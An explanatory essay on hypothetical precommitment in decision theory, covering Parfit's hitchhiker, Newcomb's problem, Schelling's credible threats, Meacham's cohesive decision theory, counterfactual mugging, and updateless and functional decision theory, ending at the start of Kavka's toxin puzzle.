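# Acting as if one had precommitted: threats, bluffs and whether the rule is stable

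## Why an agent may wish it had committed itself

An agent precommits when it removes or penalises some of its own later options, and so settles a later choice in advance. A borrower who signs a contract with a stiff penalty for late payment has precommitted to paying on time. Economists have studied such acts since the 1950s, mostly as moves in bargaining, and philosophers study them for their bearing on rational choice over time. Some decision theorists also propose the hypothetical precommitment rule, which says that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do had it foreseen its situation, whether or not it did bind itself. Although people are not ordinarily bound by contracts they never signed, the rule is appealing because of cases in which an agent chooses well at every step but ends up badly off, foresees this, and would gladly have given up some of its choices to avoid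 it.

### Expected utility and the forward-looking agent

Decision theorists describe an agent by her beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and her utilities, which are numbers for how much she wants each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is. A ticket with one chance in ten of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. (Here and below, utility rises in proportion to money.) The standard advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility.

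An agent has to take account of the act when assigning probabilities to its possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. Everyone agrees that he is wrong, but theorists disagree about which kind of connection between act and outcome should count.

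Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected value on the supposition that she performs it, so an act is good if learning that she had done it would be good news. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the evidential quantity as E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the act is a, and the causal one as E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. The two are usually equal, but they differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

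Followers of either theory normally consider their choices one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common view is that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational when it is made. A forward-looking agent of this kind always picks the act with the best expected consequences from then on. Her earlier plans, and her earlier wishes about what she would do now, carry no weight of their own.

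### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example of such an agent doing badly is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers to take her to town if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He will not be able to make her pay, but he is very good at telling whether people mean their promises, and he rescues only those he predicts will pay. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller.

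Suppose first that the driver never makes a mistake. A traveller who will pay gets the ride and ends with $999,000 after paying the fare, while one who will not pay stays in the desert and ends with nothing. Once in town, however, any traveller has $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she doesn't. Nothing she does at the cash machine can put her back in the desert, so she is $1,000 better off not paying. A forward-looking agent would therefore keep her money. She knows this in the desert, the driver sees it in her face, and he leaves without her.

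Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use these figures in *Functional Decision Theory*, which proposes a rival to both standard theories, and point out that CDT and EDT both fail here. A follower of CDT does not pay, because paying will bring about nothing further that she wants. A follower of EDT does not pay either, because she already knows she is in town, so paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer.

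Their driver is right only 99% of the time, which changes little. A traveller who will pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010. One who will not pay can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, from the times she fools him. If the driver judges payers and non-payers equally well, he only has to be right more than about 50.03% of the time for the payer to do better on average.

The traveller has every reason to want to be someone who pays, but she cannot simply decide in the desert that she will. She can sincerely decide to pay only if she expects to do it, and she knows that once in town she will conclude that she should not. She follows the standard advice at each point, so her problem does not come from ignorance or weakness of will.

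She would be saved if she could bind herself to pay. Suppose she could sign an enforceable note that costs her $5,000 if she fails to pay the fare. In town she would then pay the $1,000 fare, because refusing would cost her $5,000. The driver would foresee this and take her along. She would never pay the penalty, and she would have gained $999,000 by making one of her own options worse.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) describes binding as the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future plan, and distinguishes two ways of understanding it. In the first, the agent has extra acts available, one for each plan, that lead directly to the outcome the plan would have produced. In the second, she has the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Meacham argues that only the extra acts make a follower of standard theory better off. Willpower alone doesn't help her, because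 if she obeys the theory at every step, she can carry out only the plans she would have followed anyway.

An agent can benefit from binding itself even when nobody is predicting its choices. Meacham discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, finishing within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10. Eve treats her choices as independent of one another. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so it is a pure gain. She reasons this way every time, eats the whole apple for a utility of 1, loses 10, and ends up with −9. If she had been able to bind herself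 to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would have eaten almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

### Newcomb's problem

The hitchhiker's driver is a predictor, someone who forms an accurate expectation of what the agent will do and acts on it before the agent acts. The best-known problem with a predictor is an older one, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

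| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because her choice cannot alter what is already in the opaque box and the bottom figure in each column of the table is $1,000 higher. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, she expects $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both.

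One-boxers usually end up richer, and they count this in their favour. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational behaviour, and that anyone who responds rationally will therefore do worse. Sjölander writes that decades of debate over such cases have produced no consensus. Another recent paper, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), defends the CDT answer in two problems that others have likened to Newcomb's. One is whether to vote in a large election. The other is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did.

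The two camps disagree much less about binding oneself in advance. A follower of CDT will bind herself to taking one box if she can do so before the predictor predicts her choice, because binding herself then causes the million to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal theorist can consistently say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box. Chris_Leong writes in an entry on precommitment for the forum LessWrong that two-boxers typically grant that committing beforehand would have secured the million, but think it is too late once the prediction has been made.

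Causal theorists do not welcome every offer to bind themselves, however. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is a bad sign in that world, just as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem. Yet a follower of CDT would turn down the chance to bind herself never to smoke, because doing so would not affect the lesion, whereas binding herself in Newcomb's problem changes what the predictor expects her to do and therefore how the box is filled.

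### Threats and promises that nobody believes

Near-perfect predictors are rare, but the same problem can arise among ordinary people who think about one another's incentives. In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) examined threats that the threatener would not want to carry out, such as a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The union does not want a strike before the employer refuses its demand, and it still does not want one afterward, since the strike would hurt its own members and the threat has already failed.

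Game theorists analyse such cases by backward induction, which means working out what the last person to choose would do, and then what the person before them would do, foreseeing that choice. In the strike case, using invented figures, the pay rise is worth 10 to the union and costs the firm 10, and a strike would cost each side 50. If the firm has refused the rise, the union's officials can strike and lose 50 or drop the matter and lose nothing, so they drop it. The firm can foresee this, so it refuses and loses nothing rather than granting the rise and losing 10. The threat fails even though a strike would hurt the firm far more than the rise.

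Now suppose the officials first stir up their members so much that any official who backs down will lose his post, which is equivalent to a loss of 60. Schelling thought that union leaders did something like this. If the firm refuses the rise, the officials would now lose 50 by striking and 60 by giving way, so they would strike. The firm sees that it would lose 50 by refusing, so it grants the rise, and the officials avoid a strike and keep their posts. Schelling summed up the paradox by saying that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He also observed that the more certain it is that a threatener would carry out his threat, the less likely he is to have to.

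Promises, including the hitchhiker's, have the same structure. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. She would willingly promise not to inform on him, but once free she would have every reason to do so, and both of them may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding. Companies can bind themselves more easily because the law lets others sue them. Being sued is a burden, but if companies couldn't be sued, nobody could safely lend them money or sign a contract with them.

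In the teaching notes *credible commitments*, Slantchev (2014) sorts the ways of gaining credibility into reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Schelling's house buyer changes his payoffs. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to him, so she doesn't believe him when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. He then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would have left him $1,000 ahead before the bet, but would now leave him $4,000 behind, so he would rather walk away. If the seller still prefers $16,000 to no sale, she has to accept it. Schelling noticed that the seller may get around this by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A commitment can be harder to undo if the buyer bargains through an agent with fixed instructions, or has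 a reputation that matters in later dealings.

The simplest way to limit one's own freedom of action is to make the alternatives physically impossible. In Schelling's example, two drivers head for the same stretch of road, and one speeds up until he can no longer stop, so the other must yield. In a later and more popular version, the driver tears off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. A contributor to *How can humans make precommitments?*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that this fixes one course of action whatever happens, whereas most threats need a conditional commitment to do harm only if the other party refuses. A union, for example, wants to be bound to strike only if the firm rejects its demands.

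The discussion began with the question of what stops someone without such a device from reasoning his way out of a resolution to carry out a threat, once the threat has failed and carrying it out would be pure loss. Bets, contracts and angry union members change what the agent will want, or be able to do, when the time comes. But they require foresight and usually an outside party to enforce them, and Schelling found it odd that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way of committing themselves.

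Hardly anyone disputes that an agent should bind itself when it can and would benefit from doing so. The forum essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* takes it as common ground that an agent who can precommit to refusing a blackmailer should do so. People disagree about what an agent should do if it missed the chance to precommit or never had one. The traveller in the desert met her driver without warning and had no way to bind herself to pay him. Suppose he drove her to town anyway, either because he misjudged her or because he saw something in her that she had not seen herself, and she is now standing at the cash machine. Should she pay him, given that she would have bound herself to do so if she could?

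## The rule stated exactly

Under the hypothetical precommitment rule, the traveller should pay. The rule circulates mostly as a slogan. In *Decision theory question*, a LessWrong contributor half-remembered it as "Act in accordance with the precommittment you wish you had made" and asked which theory it came from. One reply traced it to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory. Another gave a similar slogan for updateless decision theory: find the strategy with the best payoff and follow it.

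The slogan is clear enough for the traveller's case, but it doesn't specify exactly which promise she should wish she had made. It could be a promise to pay this driver, or to pay anyone who asks her for $1,000. Either would have got her out of the desert, but the second would soon ruin her. She therefore has to choose among plans that distinguish between situations. A policy is a plan of this kind that assigns an action to every situation she might meet.

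Her wish also depends on when she makes it. In the desert she wishes she were bound to pay, but once the driver has dropped her in town she is glad that she isn't. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximises expected utility at some earlier time. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that this doesn't specify which earlier time counts. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take one box if that time falls before the prediction and two boxes if it falls after. A complete rule therefore has to fix a vantage point, the earlier state of belief and value from which the agent imagines committing herself.

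The rule also needs a way of scoring policies, because EDT and CDT can score them differently. In the smoking lesion problem, someone following EDT would commit to never smoking, because that would be evidence that she doesn't have the cancer-causing lesion, but someone following CDT would not. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* urges readers to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, but concedes that what that means still has to be worked out.

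### Meacham's version

Meacham gives a precise version of the rule in the paper that discusses Eve and the apple. In this version, a *decision problem* consists of the agent's current credences (degrees of belief), her current utilities and the acts open to her. A *comprehensive strategy*, Meacham's term for a policy, is a function that assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it.

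A decision tree represents a sequence of choices, with a decision problem at each branching point and an arrow for each act. To represent an agent who can bind herself, Meacham adds a "binding act" at every branching point for each comprehensive strategy, with an arrow straight to the outcome of following that strategy from there. The enlarged tree is a *binding tree*. When Satan offers Eve the first piece of apple, her ordinary tree has one arrow for accepting and one for declining. Her binding tree also has an arrow for taking a hundred pieces and then stopping, and one for every other pattern of acceptances and refusals. Meacham also allows for partial binding, which settles what the agent will do in some situations and leaves her other choices as they were. A promise about a single taxi fare would be an example.

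Most agents are not in a binding tree. Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" directs them to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been in one. It gives each comprehensive strategy a score, its cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy. Each w is a possible world, a complete way things might turn out, and Σ is the sum of the products over all worlds. iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for a world, and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in that world given that she follows the strategy. She should find the strategy with the highest score and perform the act it assigns to the decision problem she now faces. It matters a great deal which credences count as initial, and Meacham leans towards those she ought to have if she had no evidence at all.

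Ordinary expected utility has the same form. It is the sum of cr(w : a) × u(w), where a is a single act and cr and u are the agent's current credences and utilities. Meacham replaces acts with strategies, and current credences and utilities with initial ones.

An agent who follows this rule still uses what she has learned, because it determines which decision problem she is in, and a strategy can assign different acts to different problems. For example, her best strategy might be to carry an umbrella when she has heard a forecast of rain and to leave it at home otherwise. She ranks the strategies without using the forecast, but she needs it to know what her strategy requires today.

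In ordinary cases like this, the rule and the standard advice lead to the same act. The initial value of a strategy is a sum with one term for each piece of evidence the agent might receive. Each term is the probability of receiving that evidence multiplied by the expected utility of what she would then do. If what she does after a forecast of rain affects only how things go on days with that forecast, and likewise for other forecasts, she can maximise each term separately, which means choosing the best act in light of each forecast. The rule and the standard advice can recommend different acts when her payoff after one piece of evidence depends on what she would have done after another. Predictors create this dependence, and so do ordinary people who try to anticipate one another.

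The formula scores a strategy on the assumption that the agent will follow it. This causes a problem in one of Meacham's examples, where an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink.

There may also be no best strategy. However many pieces of apple Eve plans to take, she would do slightly better by planning to take one more. Meacham therefore permits any choice that comes within a tiny margin of the upper limit. Eve may then stop after some large number of pieces, but she never has to, because accepting the next piece is always part of some other nearly optimal strategy.

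### Causal and evidential scoring

Meacham leaves open whether to read the colon in ic(w : CS) evidentially or causally. On the evidential reading, the term is the agent's initial credence in world w conditional on her following the strategy. On the causal reading, it is how probable w would be if she were to follow the strategy.

The evidential version of the rule differs from EDT. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor put in the million only if she expected the agent to take one box after seeing what they held. An agent who follows EDT takes both boxes, since she can already see the contents and taking one would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. An agent who follows the evidential version of Meacham's rule takes one, because from the initial standpoint, people with a policy of taking one box whatever they see can expect to find the million. This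 reasoning seems to come naturally to some people. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers were evidential theorists. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also favoured one box in the transparent case. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there.

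Greene thinks a theory of this kind should pass two basic tests. Its followers should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and they should smoke in the lesion world, where abstaining deprives them of a pleasure without protecting them from anything. The evidential version fails the second test. The causal version passes it but has trouble with Newcomb's problem, because a policy can affect only future predictions.

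Suppose that the agent, from her initial standpoint, assigns probability q to the prediction not having been made yet. With a nearly perfect predictor, a policy of taking one box leaves her $999,000 better off if the prediction is still to come, because the policy causes the million to be there. If the prediction has already been made, the policy costs her $1,000. The policy therefore has the higher expected payoff only if q is greater than 0.001. That threshold is low, but if she has no evidence at all from the initial standpoint, she must somehow assign a probability to its being before or after noon on a particular day. Greene doubts that she has any definite probability for this. And if she is sure that the predictor finished before she was born, then under the causal version she takes both boxes.

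### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced a case in which the agent gets nothing for doing what she would have bound herself to do. By contrast, the traveller at the cash machine has already been rescued, and an agent who sees a full transparent box can take the million. In Nesov's case, Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people accurately and never lies, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

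| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each side of the coin has an initial credence of one half whichever policy the agent follows, so the paying policy's value ex ante, judged from the vantage point, is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Ex post, judged from the agent's current situation, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. The two judgements can conflict even if Omega is imperfect. If it predicts payers and refusers equally well, the paying policy is better ex ante as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

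With advance notice, the agent could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she didn't hand over the $100. Nesov rules this out by having her learn of the game only after the coin has landed. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay when Omega asks, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

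A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a more everyday version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys a ticket on your behalf, and it loses. Should you give him his $100 back? Several people thought so. Others pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want to encourage him to do such things again. Nesov's case also depends on the prize going only to someone who would have paid after losing, and it is unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone who would not have covered the loss.

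The figure of $4,950 also assumes that the agent ignores other games in which her policy towards Omega matters. Another commenter imagined No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Omega's game, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. Meeting Omega doesn't let her drop No-mega from the calculation, because the rule scores policies from a standpoint at which she might have met either.

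Schwarz makes a similar point with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million in the opaque box only if she finds that the agent would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. An agent disposed to take one box in the original problem therefore misses out on the million. Schwarz argues that nobody can say which disposition does better overall without knowing more about the world. A reader replied that people often extend trust to those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems right about everyday life, but it is a claim about the world, and anyone applying the rule needs beliefs of this sort because a policy's score depends on how probable the various games are.

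An agent may also be unsure what she initially believed. Meacham has a second formula for this case:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(ic) × [Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)]

The part in brackets is a strategy's score by one set of credences the agent might have started with. She multiplies that score by cr(ic), her present credence that she started with that set, and adds up the results for all the candidate sets. Suppose Omega's victim is 70% sure that she initially thought the coin fair, and 30% sure that she was already certain it would land tails. Paying scores $4,950 by the first set of credences and −$100 by the second. The total is 0.7 × $4,950 − 0.3 × $100 = $3,435, so she should still pay.

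The second formula also uses her current utilities, u, in place of her initial ones. Meacham describes an agent who at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later values only money. Under the first formula she should keep promoting happiness after she stops caring about it, but under the second she should pursue money. The second formula is closer to standard decision theory because what she should do depends only on her current beliefs and desires and on what she is able to do.

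### Close relatives of the rule

Some theories that resemble Meacham's require the agent to have actually decided beforehand. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, published in 1990, an agent who sees that a plan is best resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution even if by then she would prefer to do something else. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor that the agent drops at a particular time, and she goes on judging the plan from that point. Michael Bratman's planning theory also starts from plans that people really have, since it explains when it is rational to form and keep intentions.

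A resolute traveller who decided in the desert to pay will pay at the cash machine. But a traveller who was unconscious throughout the drive has made no resolution, and neither has Omega's victim, who had no warning. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears of the prediction only when the predictor offers her the boxes, so a resolute chooser takes both. When there is a real plan, the theories that require one can be stricter than Meacham's rule. If Eve has planned to stop at a certain piece, McClennen's and Bratman's theories would require her to stop there, while Meacham's rule would only permit it.

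Another proposal is to make one very general commitment in advance. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks people should bind themselves to taking one box in any Newcomb problem, even if they have no reason to expect to face such a problem. The general commitment in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* works the same way but covers every kind of case. Unlike Meacham's rule, these proposals require the agent to have actually made a commitment.

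*Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, by Justin Fisher, repairs Gauthier's proposal. The theory evaluates dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, by what they can be expected to cause from some critical point onward. It doesn't require a resolution, since people can have a disposition without having chosen it. Fisher thinks that appeals to intuition give no strong reason to prefer either this theory or CDT. He argues for his theory on the grounds that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

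Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, came to a similar position by asking how to design an AI's decision program. The program takes all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Dai treats the world as a larger program that runs the AI's program inside it. The AI is unsure which larger program is real, so it works out how each would run if it returned a given output, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility. It never removes the possibilities that its input has ruled out, which is why people came to call the theory updateless. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the AI starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends up with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950.

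Dai also shows that such a program can still learn. In the example, it predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and it is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities. The best policy is to assign red, at each draw, a probability equal to the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, as an agent that updated on the earlier draws would do.

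The 2009 theory chooses an output for one input at a time. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version that scores every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before receiving any input, then follows the best one. The difference matters when copies of a program have to coordinate. Suppose two copies sit in rooms marked 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. Choosing an answer for room 1 doesn't settle what the copy in room 2 will do, but choosing the mapping "A in room 1, B in room 2" settles both. The later version is very close to Meacham's. Both score whole policies by the agent's starting beliefs, but Dai's program considers what would follow logically from its having a certain output, while Meacham allows either causal or evidential scoring.

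Functional decision theory (FDT) also relies on logical consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, which a good predictor can also work out. A follower of CDT updates her beliefs on what she observes and then compares acts. A follower of FDT instead keeps her original model of the world and works out what would follow if her decision function returned a particular output for that observation. She picks the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where V is utility, P is her beliefs, x is her observation and G is a map of what depends on what. The "do" means that she sets the function's output to a and traces the effects through G.

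Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act". FDT's equation compares single outputs, though Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares whole policies. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the function's output no matter when the predictor makes it, so an FDT agent takes one box even if the predictor finished before she was born. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not depend on that output, so she smokes. Greene suggests that FDT might therefore avoid the trouble that causal scoring has with time. However, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a general method for constructing the graph G, so FDT may not give a definite answer in unfamiliar cases.

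| Theory | What the agent evaluates | From which beliefs | Real past commitment needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive decision theory | Whole policies | Initial credences, or her present estimate of them | No |
| Resolute choice | Plans | Those she held when she made the resolution | Yes |
| Planning theory | Intentions and plans | Those she held when she formed the plan | Yes |
| Disposition-based theory | Dispositions | Those that apply at the critical point | No |
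| Updateless theory | Outputs for a given input; in the later version, whole policies | Prior beliefs | No |
| Functional decision theory | Outputs of her decision function | Beliefs not updated on the observation | No |

Schwarz groups the cohesive, disposition-based and functional theories together and contrasts them with real binding. Someone who has bound herself makes no decision when the time comes, because she has turned her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan. An agent who follows one of the three theories still has to decide. Omega's victim has the $100 in her hand and nothing prevents her from keeping it, so to give it up she needs a reason that still applies after the coin has landed.

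## Can a commitment never made give a reason to act?

The usual argument for saying that Omega's victim has such a reason begins with what she would have wanted earlier:

1. If the agent had foreseen her situation, it would have been rational for her to bind herself to a certain act.
2. By following the hypothetical precommitment rule, she gets what binding herself would have got her.
3. A theory of rational choice is defective if its followers predictably do worse than they need to.
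4. Followers of CDT and EDT predictably do worse than they need to, and followers of the rule do not, so it is rational to follow the rule.

Few people dispute that binding herself would have been rational for the agent, provided she has some idea which predictors she is likely to meet. The condition is needed because she might meet Schwarz's demon, who pays people for being two-boxers. Causal theorists add only that she must bind herself early enough for it to help. The rest of the argument is more contentious.

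### Getting what binding would have secured

Meacham gives each binding act the same outcome as following the corresponding strategy, so in his version of the rule it is true almost by definition that following a strategy secures what binding would have secured. But real bonds also have effects because other people can see them. Schelling's house buyer got his price because the seller knew about his bet. Suppose the buyer makes no bet, but reasons that he would have made one if he had thought of it, and so refuses to pay more than $16,000. The seller can't read his mind and holds out for $19,000, so the buyer gives up a purchase that would have left him $1,000 better off.

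Under Meacham's formula, he could buy the house, since a policy of refusing gains him nothing if the seller cannot detect it. The slogan "do what you would have bound yourself to do" is therefore riskier than the formula. It works when the other party responds to how the agent would choose, as Omega and the driver in the desert do, but it can fail when the other party responds only to binding commitments they can see.

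Another difficulty with Eve's case is that Meacham's rule never requires her to stop. She could eat every piece and lose Eden without breaking the rule, whereas a real binding commitment would have stopped her.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The complaint that a theory's followers do predictably badly is familiar from Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defend CDT, state it as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham thinks this shows only that CDT is consistent, since an evidential theorist will deny that the rewarded choice is irrational. A better reply would show that followers of EDT also end up poor.

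Gibbard and Harper do this with the transparent boxes, where a follower of EDT usually finds only the thousand. Frank Arntzenius does it with a series of ten baseball games, where the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction, because it has no effect on the game, and backs the Yankees every time. She can expect nine wins and one loss, which leaves her $7 up. A follower of EDT backs the Red Sox every time, because she would rather win $2 than $1 if she hears that she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if she hears that she will lose. She can expect to finish $7 down.

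These cases weaken the argument as a reason to prefer EDT to CDT. But someone who follows the rule and scores policies evidentially does well in both cases. She takes one transparent box, and she backs the Yankees because that is the policy she would have chosen before the predictor told her anything. So if the argument has any force, it supports the rule over both standard theories.

### Is the theory at fault?

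In a 2004 paper, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend the standard theories by blaming Eve's expulsion on her inability to bind herself. They conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and that Eve's theory is not at fault. Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle, which the three confirmed as their view. It holds that if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory.

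Elga himself pointed out that the principle needs a restriction. Without one, it would excuse a theory on which people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't. Meacham suggests applying the principle only to theories whose advice depends on the agent's current credences and utilities and on the available acts.

Even with the restriction, causal theorists may not want the principle. It excuses EDT in the two cases meant to count against it, because a follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to taking only one transparent box before seeing the contents, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing from the predictor. It doesn't excuse CDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born. A follower of CDT takes both boxes there even if she can bind herself, because she can no longer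 affect the prediction.

Meacham's main objection relies on an analogy with tossing a coin. In a story from Gibbard and Harper, a man must choose whether to be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Weeks ago, Death wrote down the city where he will meet the man, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man would be. If the man follows CDT, then as soon as he leans towards one city, he has reason to think Death will be there and to prefer the other. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts in the desert, an hour's walk from each city, and jackals will eat him if he is still there at nightfall, five hours later. Each time he walks towards one city, he becomes convinced that Death is there and turns back. He wastes four hours this way before heading for the nearer city.

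Some causal theorists reply that the trouble would disappear if the man could let a coin decide. Meacham thinks this changes the problem, because the coin helps only if Death can't predict how it will land, and then a man who had almost no chance of surviving has an even one. Such a coin would be good to have, as omniscience would be, but a theory still has to give sensible advice to people who lack these advantages. He thinks the same is true of binding, since saying that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself only describes how she would have done in a different situation.

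Meacham accepts a weaker excuse. If no theory could save Eve unless she could bind herself, her theory would not be to blame. But his own rule allows her to stop even if she can't bind herself, so the excuse doesn't apply to the standard theories.

The analogy will persuade only those who already reject the appeal to coins. Schwarz has argued that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, and he has some sympathy for the parallel claim that they need to be able to bind themselves. On that view, Eve does badly because she falls short of the ideal. But Meacham's complaint still has some force, because people who fall short also need to know what to do.

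Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, also gives a more direct reason to doubt that a theory is defective if its followers do worse than they need to. He discusses a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, in which an agent faces Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

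| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets prediction was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets prediction was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets prediction was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so when the time comes, she will bet that the prediction was right. Whether she took one box or both, she would have made $50 more by making the other choice and betting the other way, whatever the predictor expected. Ahmed thinks this undermines CDT, since causal theorists take both boxes in the original problem because doing so is sure to pay $1,000 more.

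Schwarz replies that the agent controls only her present choice, not a whole row of the table, and should treat her later choices as if someone else were going to make them. Two people who betray each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma are in the same position, since neither could have brought about mutual cooperation alone.

If this is right, the traveller's being left in the desert doesn't show a fault in her theory. She did what she could there, given that she was not going to pay later, and in town she does best by keeping her money. The comparison with two people seems weakest in a case like hers, though, because the prisoners want different things and she wants the same things throughout. Schwarz grants that one might therefore expect the best plan and the best individual choices to agree. He thinks they can still differ, because wanting the same things at both times doesn't give her control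 over both choices at once.

### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in which the agent has to form an intention. A wealthy scholar will pay a million dollars into your bank account at midnight tonight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at telling what people intend, and whether you drink the toxin in the morning will not affect the payment.

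You would happily be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. But you know tonight that you will have nothing to gain by drinking in the morning. It is hard to see how you could intend to do something you expect to have good reason not to do. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational.

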